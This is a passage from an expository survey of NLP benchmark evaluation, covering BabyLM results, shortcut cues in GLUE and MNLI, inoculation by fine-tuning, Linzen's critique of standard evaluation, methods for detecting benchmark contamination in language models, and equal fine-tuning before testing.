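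The later contests kept both kinds of test and added others. The second also compared models on questions about images (*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, 2024). The third, reported by Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025), had nine tests without fine-tuning and seven tasks with it, according to *Once Upon a Time* (2025). *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the 2026 fine-tuning tasks as MNLI, QQP, MRPC, RTE, the Winograd sentences and two sets of reading questions. Models did well on some tasks, including QQP and MRPC, even when words were shuffled or missing, so an average over these seven need not follow BLiMP scores closely.

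Results from individual contest entries are mixed. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes models trained on conversations. The best of them scored 56.4 percent on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50 and the contest's baseline got 72.2. The models also scored below the baseline on the GLUE tasks, which is what we would expect if BLiMP predicts applied results. But they beat it on a test of tracking objects as a text describes changes to them, with a best score of 36.0 against 28.1. Whether these models appear better or worse than the baseline therefore depends on the phenomenon test.

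Translating the tests complicates the comparison further. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports on a model trained only on French and tested on French versions of the English tests. It scored 76.3 percent on BLiMP but 34.0 percent on a supplement to BLiMP, well below guessing. The paper attributes the low score to the test rather than the model. On five translated GLUE tasks, the model averaged 60.9 percent, about the same as an English baseline's 61.2.

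BabyLM includes a test, EWoK, that could help show whether a lack of world knowledge keeps models with good grammar from doing well on applied tasks. EWoK measures whether a model assigns a higher probability to a description that fits basic facts about the world than to one that doesn't. The French model's scores stayed within the range expected from guessing, and the conversation models and their baseline were also near chance. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats EWoK as supplementary because it appears noisier than BLiMP. If every model is guessing, the differences between their scores are almost entirely luck. The test's reliability is then close to zero, and by Spearman's formula its scores can't correlate much with GLUE scores, however much the GLUE tasks depend on world knowledge. Researchers would need a test of world knowledge easy enough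 for some of these models to pass.

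## What does a score mean after a model has been trained on the benchmark's own examples?

Most of the applied scores in these comparisons came from models fine-tuned on the task. This is legitimate, because GLUE supplies training sets for the purpose and keeps the test items separate. But the training and test examples usually come from the same source, and a model can exploit peculiarities they share. The same can happen with a phenomenon test suite if researchers train a model on part of it.

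### A cue that is right 90 percent of the time

During fine-tuning, a model can learn to use any feature that predicts the label, whether it is a fact about grammar or a habit of the people who wrote the examples. Dataset builders typically collect all the examples in one way and then split them at random, so a habit that appears in the training set appears about as often in the test set.

In a hypothetical dataset with two labels, a negation word in the hypothesis usually means "not entailed" and its absence usually means "entailed". Model A has learned only this cue, which gives the right label on 90 percent of items. Model B does not use the cue and works from both sentences, but it makes other errors and gets 88 percent right.

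| Test | Model A, cue only (%) | Model B, both sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark test set, same source as the training data | 90 | 88 |
| Balanced set, where the cue is uninformative | 50 | 88 |
| Set where the cue always misleads | 0 | 88 |

The benchmark ranks A above B, although A understands nothing. Real models presumably mix the two methods. If a model relies on the cue for a share q of the items and gets a share a of the others right, then

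benchmark accuracy = 0.9q + a(1 − q)

balanced accuracy = 0.5q + a(1 − q)

The score drops by 0.4q from the benchmark to the balanced set, where q is the share of items on which the model relied on the cue, so a drop of 20 points would mean that it relied on the cue for half the items. This estimate works only if the balanced set resembles the benchmark in every other way, which is rarely true.

A fine-tuned model may learn more than the cue, because one training item in ten contradicts it and a model that learned the intended rule would get those items right too. But a model can also get so few exceptions right by memorizing them or by learning a second cue. The lexical overlap shortcut that HANS tests is about this strong in MNLI, where it gives the right answer on 89 percent of the training examples to which it applies. McCoy and colleagues suggest that their 100 copies of BERT varied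 so much on HANS because many different solutions fit MNLI's training data equally well.

### The same tasks with text from other sources

In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned 21 models on GLUE's training data for every task except WNLI, then tested them on 15 datasets from other sources. Models trained on SST-2's film reviews, for example, had to classify customer reviews from Yelp and Amazon. Scores fell by 20 percent on average. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6. People who had seen instructions and a few examples from the original datasets averaged 81.3 on the new ones.

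Surface cues probably explain only part of this drop. Models trained on MRPC were tested on QQP and vice versa, and the two datasets may have different thresholds for what counts as a paraphrase. One of the two new tests for RTE was HANS, which is designed to make shortcuts fail.

The models' ranking changed less than their scores. ELECTRA-large came first on both the old and the new data, while T5-large and RoBERTa-large, which were 0.13 points apart on GLUE, swapped places. In most cases, scores on the two kinds of data rose together in a roughly straight line. Yang and colleagues still describe GLUE scores as less useful for predicting performance in practice. That seems right for someone who needs to know how many mistakes a system will make, but their results suggest that GLUE is a fairly good guide for choosing between systems.

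A single test from another source can mislead as well. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI and tested them on seven other datasets. The largest OPT model, trained on SNLI, scored 96.1 percent on SNLI and 86.0 on MNLI. It scored 49.7 on PAWS, the paraphrase test that depends on word order, where guessing gives 50. The largest OLMo2 model scored 69.6 on PAWS but only 60.7 on SciTail, an inference dataset made from science questions, where the OPT model scored 76.8.

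They also asked whether a model that improves on one new dataset tends to improve on the others. A model that gets better at its own task will usually get better everywhere, so they first removed that effect. At several points during training, they predicted the score on each new dataset from the score on the original one, and kept the difference between the actual and predicted scores:

e = actual score on the new dataset − predicted score

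These differences were positively correlated for some pairs of datasets and negatively correlated for others, and the direction for a given pair could change from one model to another. A good result on HANS therefore doesn't guarantee a good one on PAWS. It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary fine-tuning, because 128 examples give a model much less opportunity to learn a dataset's cues than MNLI's full training set does.

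### Training on puns

Poliak and colleagues first tested their MNLI-trained InferSent on the Diverse NLI Collection, a set of tests of specific semantic phenomena, without further training. They then continued its training on each part of the collection in turn. They did the same with a model that saw only the hypotheses.

| Part of the collection | After MNLI only (%) | After further training (%) | Hypothesis-only, after further training (%) | Gap between the last two |
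|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 56.50 | 83.50 | 49.33 | 34.2 |
| Puns | 56.04 | 92.48 | 60.36 | 32.1 |
| Event factuality | 54.88 | 83.03 | 70.64 | 12.4 |
| Verb meaning (VerbCorner) | 45.33 | 88.45 | 76.82 | 11.6 |
| Verb meaning (VerbNet) | 45.73 | 78.05 | 68.29 | 9.8 |
| Verb meaning (MegaVeridicality) | 55.92 | 85.11 | 77.83 | 7.3 |
| Relation extraction | 66.75 | 76.08 | 69.91 | 6.2 |
| Named entities | 52.99 | 92.37 | 91.62 | 0.8 |

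The improvement of nearly 40 points on named entities probably reflects the strong surface cues in that part. The result on puns looks much better, because InferSent must have used the premises to reach 92.48 percent. A premise in the puns part has the form "Kim heard that masks have no face value", and the hypothesis is either "Kim heard a pun" or "Kim did not hear a pun". Each sentence comes with both hypotheses, so a model that assumes every sentence is a pun will be right as often as the sentences are puns. That was presumably about 60 percent of the time, which explains the hypothesis-only model's score of 60.36 percent.

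When InferSent trained on the pun examples without MNLI, it also scored exactly 60.36, so it had probably learned only that most of the sentences were puns. Training on MNLI seems to have given the model a general ability to compare sentences, which it could apply to puns.

It is less certain that the model learned what makes a sentence a pun, which is a word that supports two meanings at once. The hypothesis-only comparison can't detect cues in the premise, and jokes often follow set formulas. In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) identified six common patterns in a cleaned version of one of the two pun collections that Poliak and colleagues had used. One pattern was "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest" and its many variants. Of the 173 test sentences with one of the six patterns, 171 were puns.

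They also fine-tuned RoBERTa on this collection. It reached an F1 of 92.5 on test sentences from the same source, although none of the punning words in the test set had appeared in training. On two other sets, in which half the sentences were puns and the rest were puns reworded to remove the joke, it scored 64.0 and 65.7. A program that called every sentence a pun would have scored about 66.7 on both.

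RoBERTa had apparently learned to recognize sentences that sound like jokes. The six patterns can't be the whole explanation, since only 13 percent of the original test sentences contain one. The other two sets are also harder by design, because each non-pun closely resembles a real pun. But a model that detected second meanings should have classified a sentence differently once its second meaning was gone. InferSent's 92.48 percent may reflect the same kind of learning, since its test sentences came from the same collections as its training sentences.

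### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, introduced inoculation, the check in which a model that has failed a test trains on a small part of it. They then measure the model on both the test and its original dataset, and distinguish three outcomes:

- The model now does well on both. The original data probably lacked examples of this kind, and the model could learn from them once it had some.
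- Neither score changes much. The model itself probably can't handle the problem.
- The score on the original dataset falls. The two datasets conflict in some way, for example because one contains a cue that the other lacks.

Liu and colleagues tried this on five of the stress tests by Naik and colleagues, using two neural models trained on MNLI. The first outcome occurred with the tests that add "and true is true" or "and false is not true" to the hypothesis. After training on only 100 examples, one of the models, ESIM, had closed more than 90 percent of the gap between its MNLI score and its score on these tests. The second outcome occurred with spelling mistakes and very long premises, though ESIM had lost only 2.5 points on the long premises to begin with.

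The third outcome occurred with numbers. ESIM needed 100 examples to close the whole gap, and the other model needed 750, but both became worse at MNLI. Liu and colleagues doubted that any model could learn arithmetic from so few examples. They looked at the data and found three rules that label most of it correctly without reading a single number:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This is right for all 1,235 such examples.
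2. If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral". This is right for 2,532 of 2,664.
3. Otherwise, answer "entailment". This is right for 2,466 of 3,697.

Together the rules give the correct answer for 6,233 of the 7,596 examples, or 82 percent. There is no particular reason to expect a model that has never trained on the number test to follow them, so a good score would be fair evidence that it can compare quantities. After training on the test's examples, a model could get the same score just by learning the rules.

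A model can pass the negation test by ignoring the added clause. Its recovery after training on the test's examples therefore shows that the original failure was easy to fix, but is little evidence of how well the model handles negation in general.

The third outcome has turned up in other tasks. Liu and colleagues tested two models on the reading-comprehension questions with distracting sentences that Bowman later wrote about. After training on 400 examples, one model closed more than 60 percent of the gap, but its performance on the original questions fell by 7 percent. The distracting sentence always came last in the passage, so the model could have learned to skip it. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports that on inferences from tables, RoBERTa also did better on altered tests and worse on the original ones after training on a few hundred altered examples.

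### Semantic fragments

A stronger version of the method uses harder logic and many more examples. In *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019) generated eight datasets from small parts of English whose rules of meaning are precisely defined, so the labels are correct by construction. Six cover basic logic, such as negation, quantifiers, counting and comparatives. For example, "Dave has only visited Israel" entails that he didn't visit Russia. The other two cover monotonicity, the property behind the hummingbird pair in GLUE's diagnostic set.

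BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI, averaged 47.3 percent on the logic datasets and 62.8 on monotonicity. Richardson and colleagues then trained it further on up to 3,000 examples of each dataset. They tried many training settings and kept the version with the highest value of

(score on the new dataset + score on the original dataset) / 2

They call this "lossless inoculation" because it avoids versions of a model that learn the new material by forgetting the old. After a few minutes of retraining, BERT's averages rose to 98.0 and 97.8 percent, and its accuracy on MNLI fell by 1.3 points. ESIM reached 86.4 and 96.5 percent but lost 5.9 points on MNLI. The third model, which can't represent word order, reached only 71.7 percent on logic and lost 6.7 points on MNLI. As expected, it had particular trouble with comparatives, since it can't distinguish "John is taller than Erik" from "Erik is taller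 than John".

BERT's results are hard to explain by memorized vocabulary. The people and places in the logic tests did not occur in the training examples, and BERT also did well when none of the nouns and verbs in the monotonicity sentences had appeared in its training examples. But the test sentences followed the same templates as the training sentences. Models trained on the fragments and no other inference data scored below chance on ordinary NLI benchmarks and even on GLUE's diagnostic set, which covers many of the same logical phenomena in more varied sentences. Richardson and colleagues leave open how far models trained on such narrow material can generalize beyond it.

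Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, tested this by making the training and test examples differ in one respect at a time. They used BERT and two phenomena from GLUE's diagnostic set, the dative alternation ("I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him") and numerical reasoning ("more than 7 years" entails "more than 2 years"). BERT had learned little about either from MNLI, with an accuracy of about 51 percent on the dative alternation and 40 percent on numerical reasoning.

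Further training seemed to fix both problems. Accuracy on numbers became nearly perfect, though this took up to 100,000 examples and lowered MNLI accuracy by as much as 6.5 points. But when Rozen and colleagues trained BERT on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299, its accuracy stayed below 70 percent even after 20,000 examples. The training range contains only 380 ordered pairs of different numbers, and Rozen and colleagues think BERT mostly memorized them. The low accuracy on unfamiliar numbers suggests a weakness in the model, whereas by the inoculation criteria the high accuracy on familiar numbers would have suggested a gap in MNLI.

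BERT did better with datives. It generalized to verbs that were not in the training examples, so it had not just memorized facts about "bake" or "lend". It generalized less well from short, simple sentences to long, complicated ones. How well a model generalizes thus depends on the phenomenon and on how the test sentences differ from the training sentences, so a test set made from the training templates can't measure it.

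### Linzen's objection

In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020), Tal Linzen, who also worked on HANS, used such findings to criticize GLUE-style evaluation in general. He calls the standard procedure "Pretraining-Agnostic Identically Distributed" (PAID) evaluation, in which developers pretrain a model on as much text as they like, fine-tune it on a benchmark's training set, and test it on examples from the same source.

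His first complaint is that the leaderboard doesn't account for the amount of pretraining text, so a design that learns well from little text has no chance of winning. T5 scored more than 20 points higher than BERT on SuperGLUE, but the two have similar designs and differ mainly in scale. By his estimate, BERT's pretraining text contained 3.3 billion words and T5's about 130 billion, while a person hears fewer than 100 million before adulthood.

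Linzen's second complaint is that a test from the same source as the training data rewards a model for learning that source's accidents. A model that links "not" with contradiction does well on SNLI, but it will wrongly conclude that "the man is awake" contradicts "the man is not sleeping". He proposes several changes:

- Every model should learn from the same pretraining text, of moderate size, with separate contests for smaller amounts and for different languages.
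- Experts should write controlled test sets that show how a person would do the task and that shortcuts can't solve.
- Nobody should fine-tune a model on the benchmark itself. Models should learn the task from some other dataset, which could be one of GLUE's, and preferably from few examples.
- Papers should report results for each task and phenomenon. GLUE already did so, but Linzen notes that few people paid attention to anything except the average.

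BabyLM's limits on training text are close to the first proposal. The third is harder to assess, because a model can benefit from a benchmark's cues without training on it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from MNLI and from Adversarial NLI, whose writers tried to fool a model. They measured the share of each system's above-chance performance that remained:

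R = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (normal score − chance)

RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI, kept 72 percent of its performance on MNLI, while a larger version, fine-tuned on several inference datasets including Adversarial NLI, kept 24 percent on Adversarial NLI. Four open-weight language models not fine-tuned for the study showed the same contrast, keeping 47 to 70 percent on MNLI and 14 to 29 percent on Adversarial NLI. On new examples that none of the models could have seen, all eight language models tested kept more of their performance when the examples were written in MNLI's style than when they were written without its best-known cues. Keeping a benchmark out of fine-tuning is therefore not enough if its examples still contain cues like these, and Linzen's third proposal depends on the second.

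Testing without any training can also be unfair to the model. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) argues that a failure counts against a model only if its training data contained enough information to succeed. Under the paper's definition, the data must show every operation applied to every kind of input it can receive. For example, there are eight sentences of the form "if p then q" when p and q are each true or false and q may have "not" in front of it. Four can be enough for training if they show "if ... then" with every combination of true and false parts, and show both true and false values of q with and without "not". A model that works out the meaning step by step can then evaluate the other four.

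Geiger and colleagues built inference tasks with quantifiers and negation that meet this standard. Ordinary neural networks still failed them. Only networks designed to match up the parts of the two sentences did well, and even these made mistakes. Missing data therefore can't explain these failures, though it may explain others. Nobody can apply the definition this strictly to a pretrained model, because its pretraining text is too large and varied to check this way. For instance, Rozen and colleagues trained BERT on examples that contained only numbers from 30 to 49, but its pretraining text surely contained many others.

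### Reasons for fine-tuning on the benchmark

Linzen accepts that leaderboards are useful, because a single number lets some groups specialize in making tests and others in building models. He also grants that models that do well under PAID are valuable in applications, but he objects that they may bring us no closer to machines that learn language as people do. Someone with a different goal could reasonably keep the training sets.

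One advantage of training every model on the same examples is that it makes their preparation more equal. BERT, for example, can't produce inference labels until it is trained to. Labelled examples also convey conventions that are hard to put into instructions, such as QQP's standard for when two questions match. Without training, a test would partly measure whether a model guesses the convention. Some researchers have proposed giving modern language models equal fine-tuning before comparing them for the same reason. But GLUE equalizes preparation only partly, since it doesn't limit pretraining and allows extra data, such as the MNLI pairs that RoBERTa's developers used for RTE.

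The other advantage is realism, since many organizations fine-tune a model on their own labelled records and then use it on new records of the same kind. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes an NLI experiment in which fine-tuning worked better than prompting. Three fine-tuned models had F1 scores between 73 and 77, while the better of two prompted language models, Llama-2, scored 52. A fourth fine-tuned model, RoBERTa, lost only about 2 percent when tested on other subdomains. Llama-2 dates from 2023, so the gap may be much smaller with current models.

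Suppose an insurer trains a model to sort claims by urgency, and most of the urgent claims mention a hospital. The word "hospital" is a surface cue, like "thrilling" in a film review, and it will also work on new claims. A test on held-out claims will therefore correctly estimate the model's accuracy on next month's claims, as long as the claims don't change. If the insurer adds a question about hospital visits to its form, every claim will contain the word, and the old test score will no longer be a reliable estimate of the model's accuracy.

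## What happens when benchmark tasks or answers are in a language model's general training data?

A researcher who fine-tunes BERT on GLUE knows which labelled examples the model has learned from. For most newer language models, only the developer could know this. Developers train these models on a large part of the public web, which includes copies of many benchmarks, and often add practice material that resembles benchmark questions.

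Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish two ways training data can affect a benchmark score. Contamination occurs when the data includes the benchmark's own test items or answers, which researchers agree is wrong. Training on the test task means using material that resembles the benchmark's task but doesn't include its test items. Dominguez-Olmedo et al. consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, since developers who want a model to answer questions have good reason to train it on similar questions.

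A benchmark score alone doesn't show whether a model memorized answers or trained on similar examples. Suppose three models each get 70 percent on a published inference test with two labels. Model A has never seen the task. Model B has memorized 40 percent of the answers and guesses the rest, which gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Model C has trained on thousands of similar sentence pairs.

| Hypothetical model | Published test (%) | New items (%) | New items, after the same fine-tuning for all (%) |
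|---|---|---|---|
| A, no exposure | 70 | 70 | 85 |
| B, memorized answers | 70 | 50 | 65 |
| C, practiced the task | 70 | 70 | 71 |

New test items reveal that Model B memorized answers, but they can't distinguish Model A from Model C. Showing that A has more potential requires giving A and C the same practice.

### How benchmark tasks enter general training

GLUE-style tasks became general training material through instruction tuning, in which developers fine-tune a model on many tasks, each phrased as a request in ordinary language. Wei, Bosma and colleagues did this with 62 existing datasets in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) and called the resulting model FLAN. They wrote ten templates for each dataset and sorted the datasets into 12 clusters. The inference cluster includes four GLUE tasks: MNLI, QNLI, RTE and WNLI.

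In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) built a similar model, T0, with templates from 36 contributors. In one of their templates for inference tasks, the model has to say whether the hypothesis is true if the premise is true.

Both teams wanted to know whether such training helps with unfamiliar tasks, so they kept some tasks out of it. To test FLAN on inference, Wei and colleagues trained a version without inference datasets. They also left out the paraphrase datasets, which they considered too similar. Given no examples, this version did much better on RTE than GPT-3, a larger model, did with a few. Sanh and colleagues held out inference too, partly because most people can judge whether one sentence follows from another without being taught. But they trained a later version of their model, T0++, on all of SuperGLUE except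 RTE and CommitmentBank.

A company that wants the most useful model has little reason to hold any data out of training. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instruction data in pretraining, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pretraining mixtures partly by benchmark performance. Even ordinary web text contains some explicit tasks, such as lists of trivia questions with answers. We therefore can't assume that an older model and a newer one are equally unprepared for a test just because neither was fine-tuned for it. Li and Flanigan, in *Task Contamination*, raise the same problem for tests that give a model only a few examples, since it may have seen many more in training.

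Developers can also choose pretraining text because it resembles a benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes one such method, BETR, which compares ten million web documents with the training examples of chosen benchmarks and ranks each document by its closest match. A fast classifier learns to recognize high-ranking documents and scores the rest of the collection. The language model then trains on the top tenth.

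When BETR targeted ten benchmarks, it needed about half as much computing power as a strong existing filter to reach the same average score on them. The ten include exam questions and common-sense problems but no GLUE or SuperGLUE tasks. Removing documents that overlapped with the test items lowered the average by only 0.2 points, so contamination doesn't explain the gain.

The improvement did not carry over to other tests. In a longer training run, the BETR model scored 66.5 on the ten target benchmarks, compared with 64.8 for the model trained with the existing filter. On 39 other benchmarks, it scored 44.2, compared with 46.3. Someone who saw only the first set of scores would pick the model that did worse on the other 39 benchmarks. When the researchers instead used those 39 as the target, the resulting model did about as well on both groups as the one trained with the existing filter.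 Choosing text to match a wide range of tasks seems to harm general ability less than choosing text to match a few.

### Memorized GLUE items

Researchers without access to a model's training data can look for contamination by checking whether the model can reproduce test items. In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the names of a dataset and split (training, validation or test), along with the first part of an item and its label. They asked the models to complete the item exactly as it appears in the dataset. For comparison, they asked for a suitable continuation without naming the dataset.

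They tried ten random items from each split. Under their most accurate rule, they counted a split as contaminated if the model produced at least one exact match or two near-exact ones. To check the rule, they trained GPT-3.5 on part of each of three datasets, including RTE, and it then reproduced at least one item from each dataset exactly.

GPT-4 reproduced items from WNLI's training and validation sets and from RTE's training set, but not from RTE's validation set. GPT-3.5 did not reproduce items from any of these sets closely enough to count as reproduction. GLUE keeps WNLI's test answers private, so memorized validation items would not directly raise a leaderboard score. They could still inflate validation scores, which researchers often report to avoid using the submission site.

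In one WNLI item, a dog chases a cat up a tree, and the next sentence is "It waited at the top." Given the dataset's name and told that the label was entailment, GPT-4 completed the pair with "The cat waited at the top", which matches the dataset exactly. Without the dataset's name, it wrote a longer sentence about the cat being at the top of the tree. Golchin and Surdeanu argue that only contamination can explain such a difference, but a model that knew how WNLI replaces pronouns could also work out the missing sentence without having seen the item. This wouldn't work for RTE, whose hypotheses don't follow such a simple rule.

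A negative result is also weak evidence, because ten items are a small sample. If a model could reproduce 10 percent of a dataset, a random sample of ten would include none of those items about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

Golchin and Surdeanu (2025), in *Data Contamination Quiz*, later used an easier test. The model sees an original item along with three versions in which GPT-4 has replaced some words with synonyms, and has to pick the original or answer "none of these". Models tend to favor certain positions, such as option A. Golchin and Surdeanu therefore first gave each model a quiz without the originals, and then placed the originals in positions that it had rarely chosen. The share of originals it picked is the upper estimate of contamination. The lower estimate corrects for lucky picks:

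lower estimate = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of originals the model picked, and p_e is how often it chose the same position when no original was there. On WNLI, GPT-4 picked 50.7 percent of the originals. The published lower estimate of 45.3 percent implies that p_e was about 9.9 percent, since (0.507 − 0.099) / (1 − 0.099) ≈ 0.453.

| Model | WNLI items reproduced (%) | WNLI quiz estimate (%) | RTE items reproduced (%) | RTE quiz estimate (%) |
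|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.5 | 45–51 | 1 | 60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.8 | 7–13 | 1 | 65–71 |
| Llama 2 | 0 | 11–23 | 0 | 30–40 |

All of these figures are for validation sets. The quiz results suggest that GPT-4 had seen more than half of the RTE validation items, although the earlier test detected no contamination there.

A control experiment suggests that awkward-sounding synonyms do not explain why the models picked the originals. On two datasets from 2023 that were not in the training data of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, the models picked at most 5 percent of the originals. After training on the items, they picked between 70 and 87 percent.

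The quiz may still overstate how much of RTE itself the models had seen, because many RTE premises come from news reports and a model could recognize a sentence from the original article. The quiz also doesn't test whether a model remembers the answers, since all four versions of an item carry the same correct label. The 2023 test didn't test this either, because it supplied the label in the request. A model that recognizes 60 percent of RTE's pairs may therefore remember the answers to far fewer.

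Developers could settle many of these questions by reporting how much of each test set appears in their training data. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked whether 30 developers had done this for their leading models with results published before September 2024. Only nine provided enough information. Four had released their training data, and five had published an analysis of the overlap or explained how they had removed it.

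Zhang, Klyman and their co-authors cite GPT-4 as an example of why this matters. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did very well on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and said there was no contamination. Others later found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones they tried. Tests by outsiders can't fully replace disclosure, since a developer could train a model not to reveal what it has memorized.

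### Equal fine-tuning before the test

Training on the test task is even harder to detect than contamination, because there are no specific test items to look for. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore suggest training every model on the same task-relevant data before testing it.

They compared 56 base models, which are models without a separate stage of instruction tuning, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks, MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. Newer models often train with more computing power, so they estimated the advantage of newer models at equal compute with the formula

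accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + error

Here r is the accuracy of guessing, C is the compute used in pretraining, and c is the value of log C at which a model starts to do better than guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers began to describe practices like adding instruction data to pretraining, and 0 for older models. The coefficient θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

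Next, they fine-tuned all the models on the same material. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 mathematics examples.

| Comparison at equal compute | Lead on MMLU (points) | Lead on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models, without fine-tuning | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer over older models, after equal fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
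| Older models with practice over older models without it | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups of older models, after further fine-tuning for both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The newer models' lead almost disappeared, mainly because the older models improved so much. The last two rows come from an experiment in which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues deliberately gave some older models practice. This produced a lead like that of the newer models, and further fine-tuning of both groups removed it.

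They also found evidence that newer models led on MMLU because of practice with multiple-choice questions rather than memorized answers. Researchers usually score two other multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead under this scoring, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the same questions listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does. Scoring MMLU by probability reduced the newer models' lead to 0.8 points. Memorized answers should have helped in both formats, so newer models had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing much more.

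These results compare older and newer models at equal compute. Newer models can still be better when they are trained with more compute, which usually raises scores even after all the models have had the same training on the task. The study covers only open models up to early 2024, and neither benchmark is part of GLUE.

### Rankings on GLUE tasks after equal practice

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training set, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, and compared the rankings of the fine-tuned models with those of the original models.

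Seven of the 24 benchmarks are GLUE tasks (MNLI, QNLI, RTE, CoLA, SST-2, MRPC and QQP), and two more, WiC and BoolQ, are from SuperGLUE. The other two GLUE tasks, WNLI and STS-B, are missing. None of the 24 is a phenomenon test suite. The closest are CoLA and WiC, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but neither has separate scores for different phenomena here. Each benchmark needed at least 1,000 training examples, which ruled out WNLI and suites made only for testing, such as FraCaS and GLUE's diagnostic set.

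| Measure | Without fine-tuning | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between rankings, all pairs of benchmarks (Kendall's tau) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Agreement among the nine language-understanding benchmarks | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Agreement between those nine and the five question-answering benchmarks | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Variation in scores explained by a single factor | 70% | 86% |

A tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank 76 percent of model pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.76 means 88 percent. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. The dominant factor also became stronger, and models trained with more compute tended to score higher on it.

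The language-understanding group consists of the seven GLUE tasks, WiC and Adversarial NLI. Before fine-tuning, model rankings on this group agreed little with those on question answering. Most of this disagreement seems to have come from differences in how much the models had trained on each kind of task, rather than from the tasks needing different abilities. The same could be true of disagreements between applied tasks and phenomenon test suites, but the study did not test this, since it included no such suites.

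Fine-tuning itself might have made the models more alike. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each original model predicted text from 2025, which could not have been in any of the models' training data. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the rankings after fine-tuning (an average tau of 0.78), so the fine-tuned scores seem to reflect something the models already had. For instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51, perhaps because instruction tuning makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

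The choice of benchmarks may have made the results look somewhat better. Zhang and colleagues dropped six candidate benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. The models also range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, which makes it easier for rankings to agree. But the size range was the same before fine-tuning, so it doesn't explain why agreement rose.

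### What equal fine-tuning can't tell us

Equal fine-tuning allows a fairer comparison of how well models will do after someone adapts them, which is useful to a company that plans to train a model on its own records. A company that will use a model as it is should still look at scores without fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both sets of scores.

Fine-tuning doesn't remove contamination. After fine-tuning, Model B in the earlier example would get 65 percent on new items but 79 percent on the published test (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.65), because it would still have 40 percent of the answers memorized. It would score higher than Model C on the published test despite being worse at the task.

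A fair ranking of models also doesn't show that a task measures understanding. Every model learns from the same training set, including any surface cues in it, so a fair ranking on MNLI may partly reflect how well models pick up the habits of crowdworkers. The 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned on MNLI were prepared equally and scored almost equally there, but their scores on HANS differed widely. High agreement between benchmarks doesn't solve this either, since a larger model could be better at both understanding sentences and finding cues.

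There are practical limits as well. Many newer benchmarks have no training set, and some companies don't make it easy to fine-tune their models.

### Equal practice without a training set

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) describes a way to give models equal practice with only one labelled example. The method uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earn a reward. The model first practices on the labelled example until it learns what kind of answer the benchmark requires. It then answers each test question many times, without access to the correct answer, and earns a reward whenever an answer matches its most common one.

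This raised the correlation between model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, from 0.58 to 0.91. It also nearly closed an average gap of 27 points between a base model for mathematics and versions that other researchers had trained to reason better. Some versions kept a lead, particularly one that learned from a stronger model's answers, so not all the reported gains came from familiarity with the task.

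SuperGLUE's ban on using unlabelled test items would rule out this method. Using such items is unfair if only one team does it, but less so if every model gets the same treatment. To check that the models were not just adapting to particular questions, Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of a test set and found that accuracy on the other half was almost the same.

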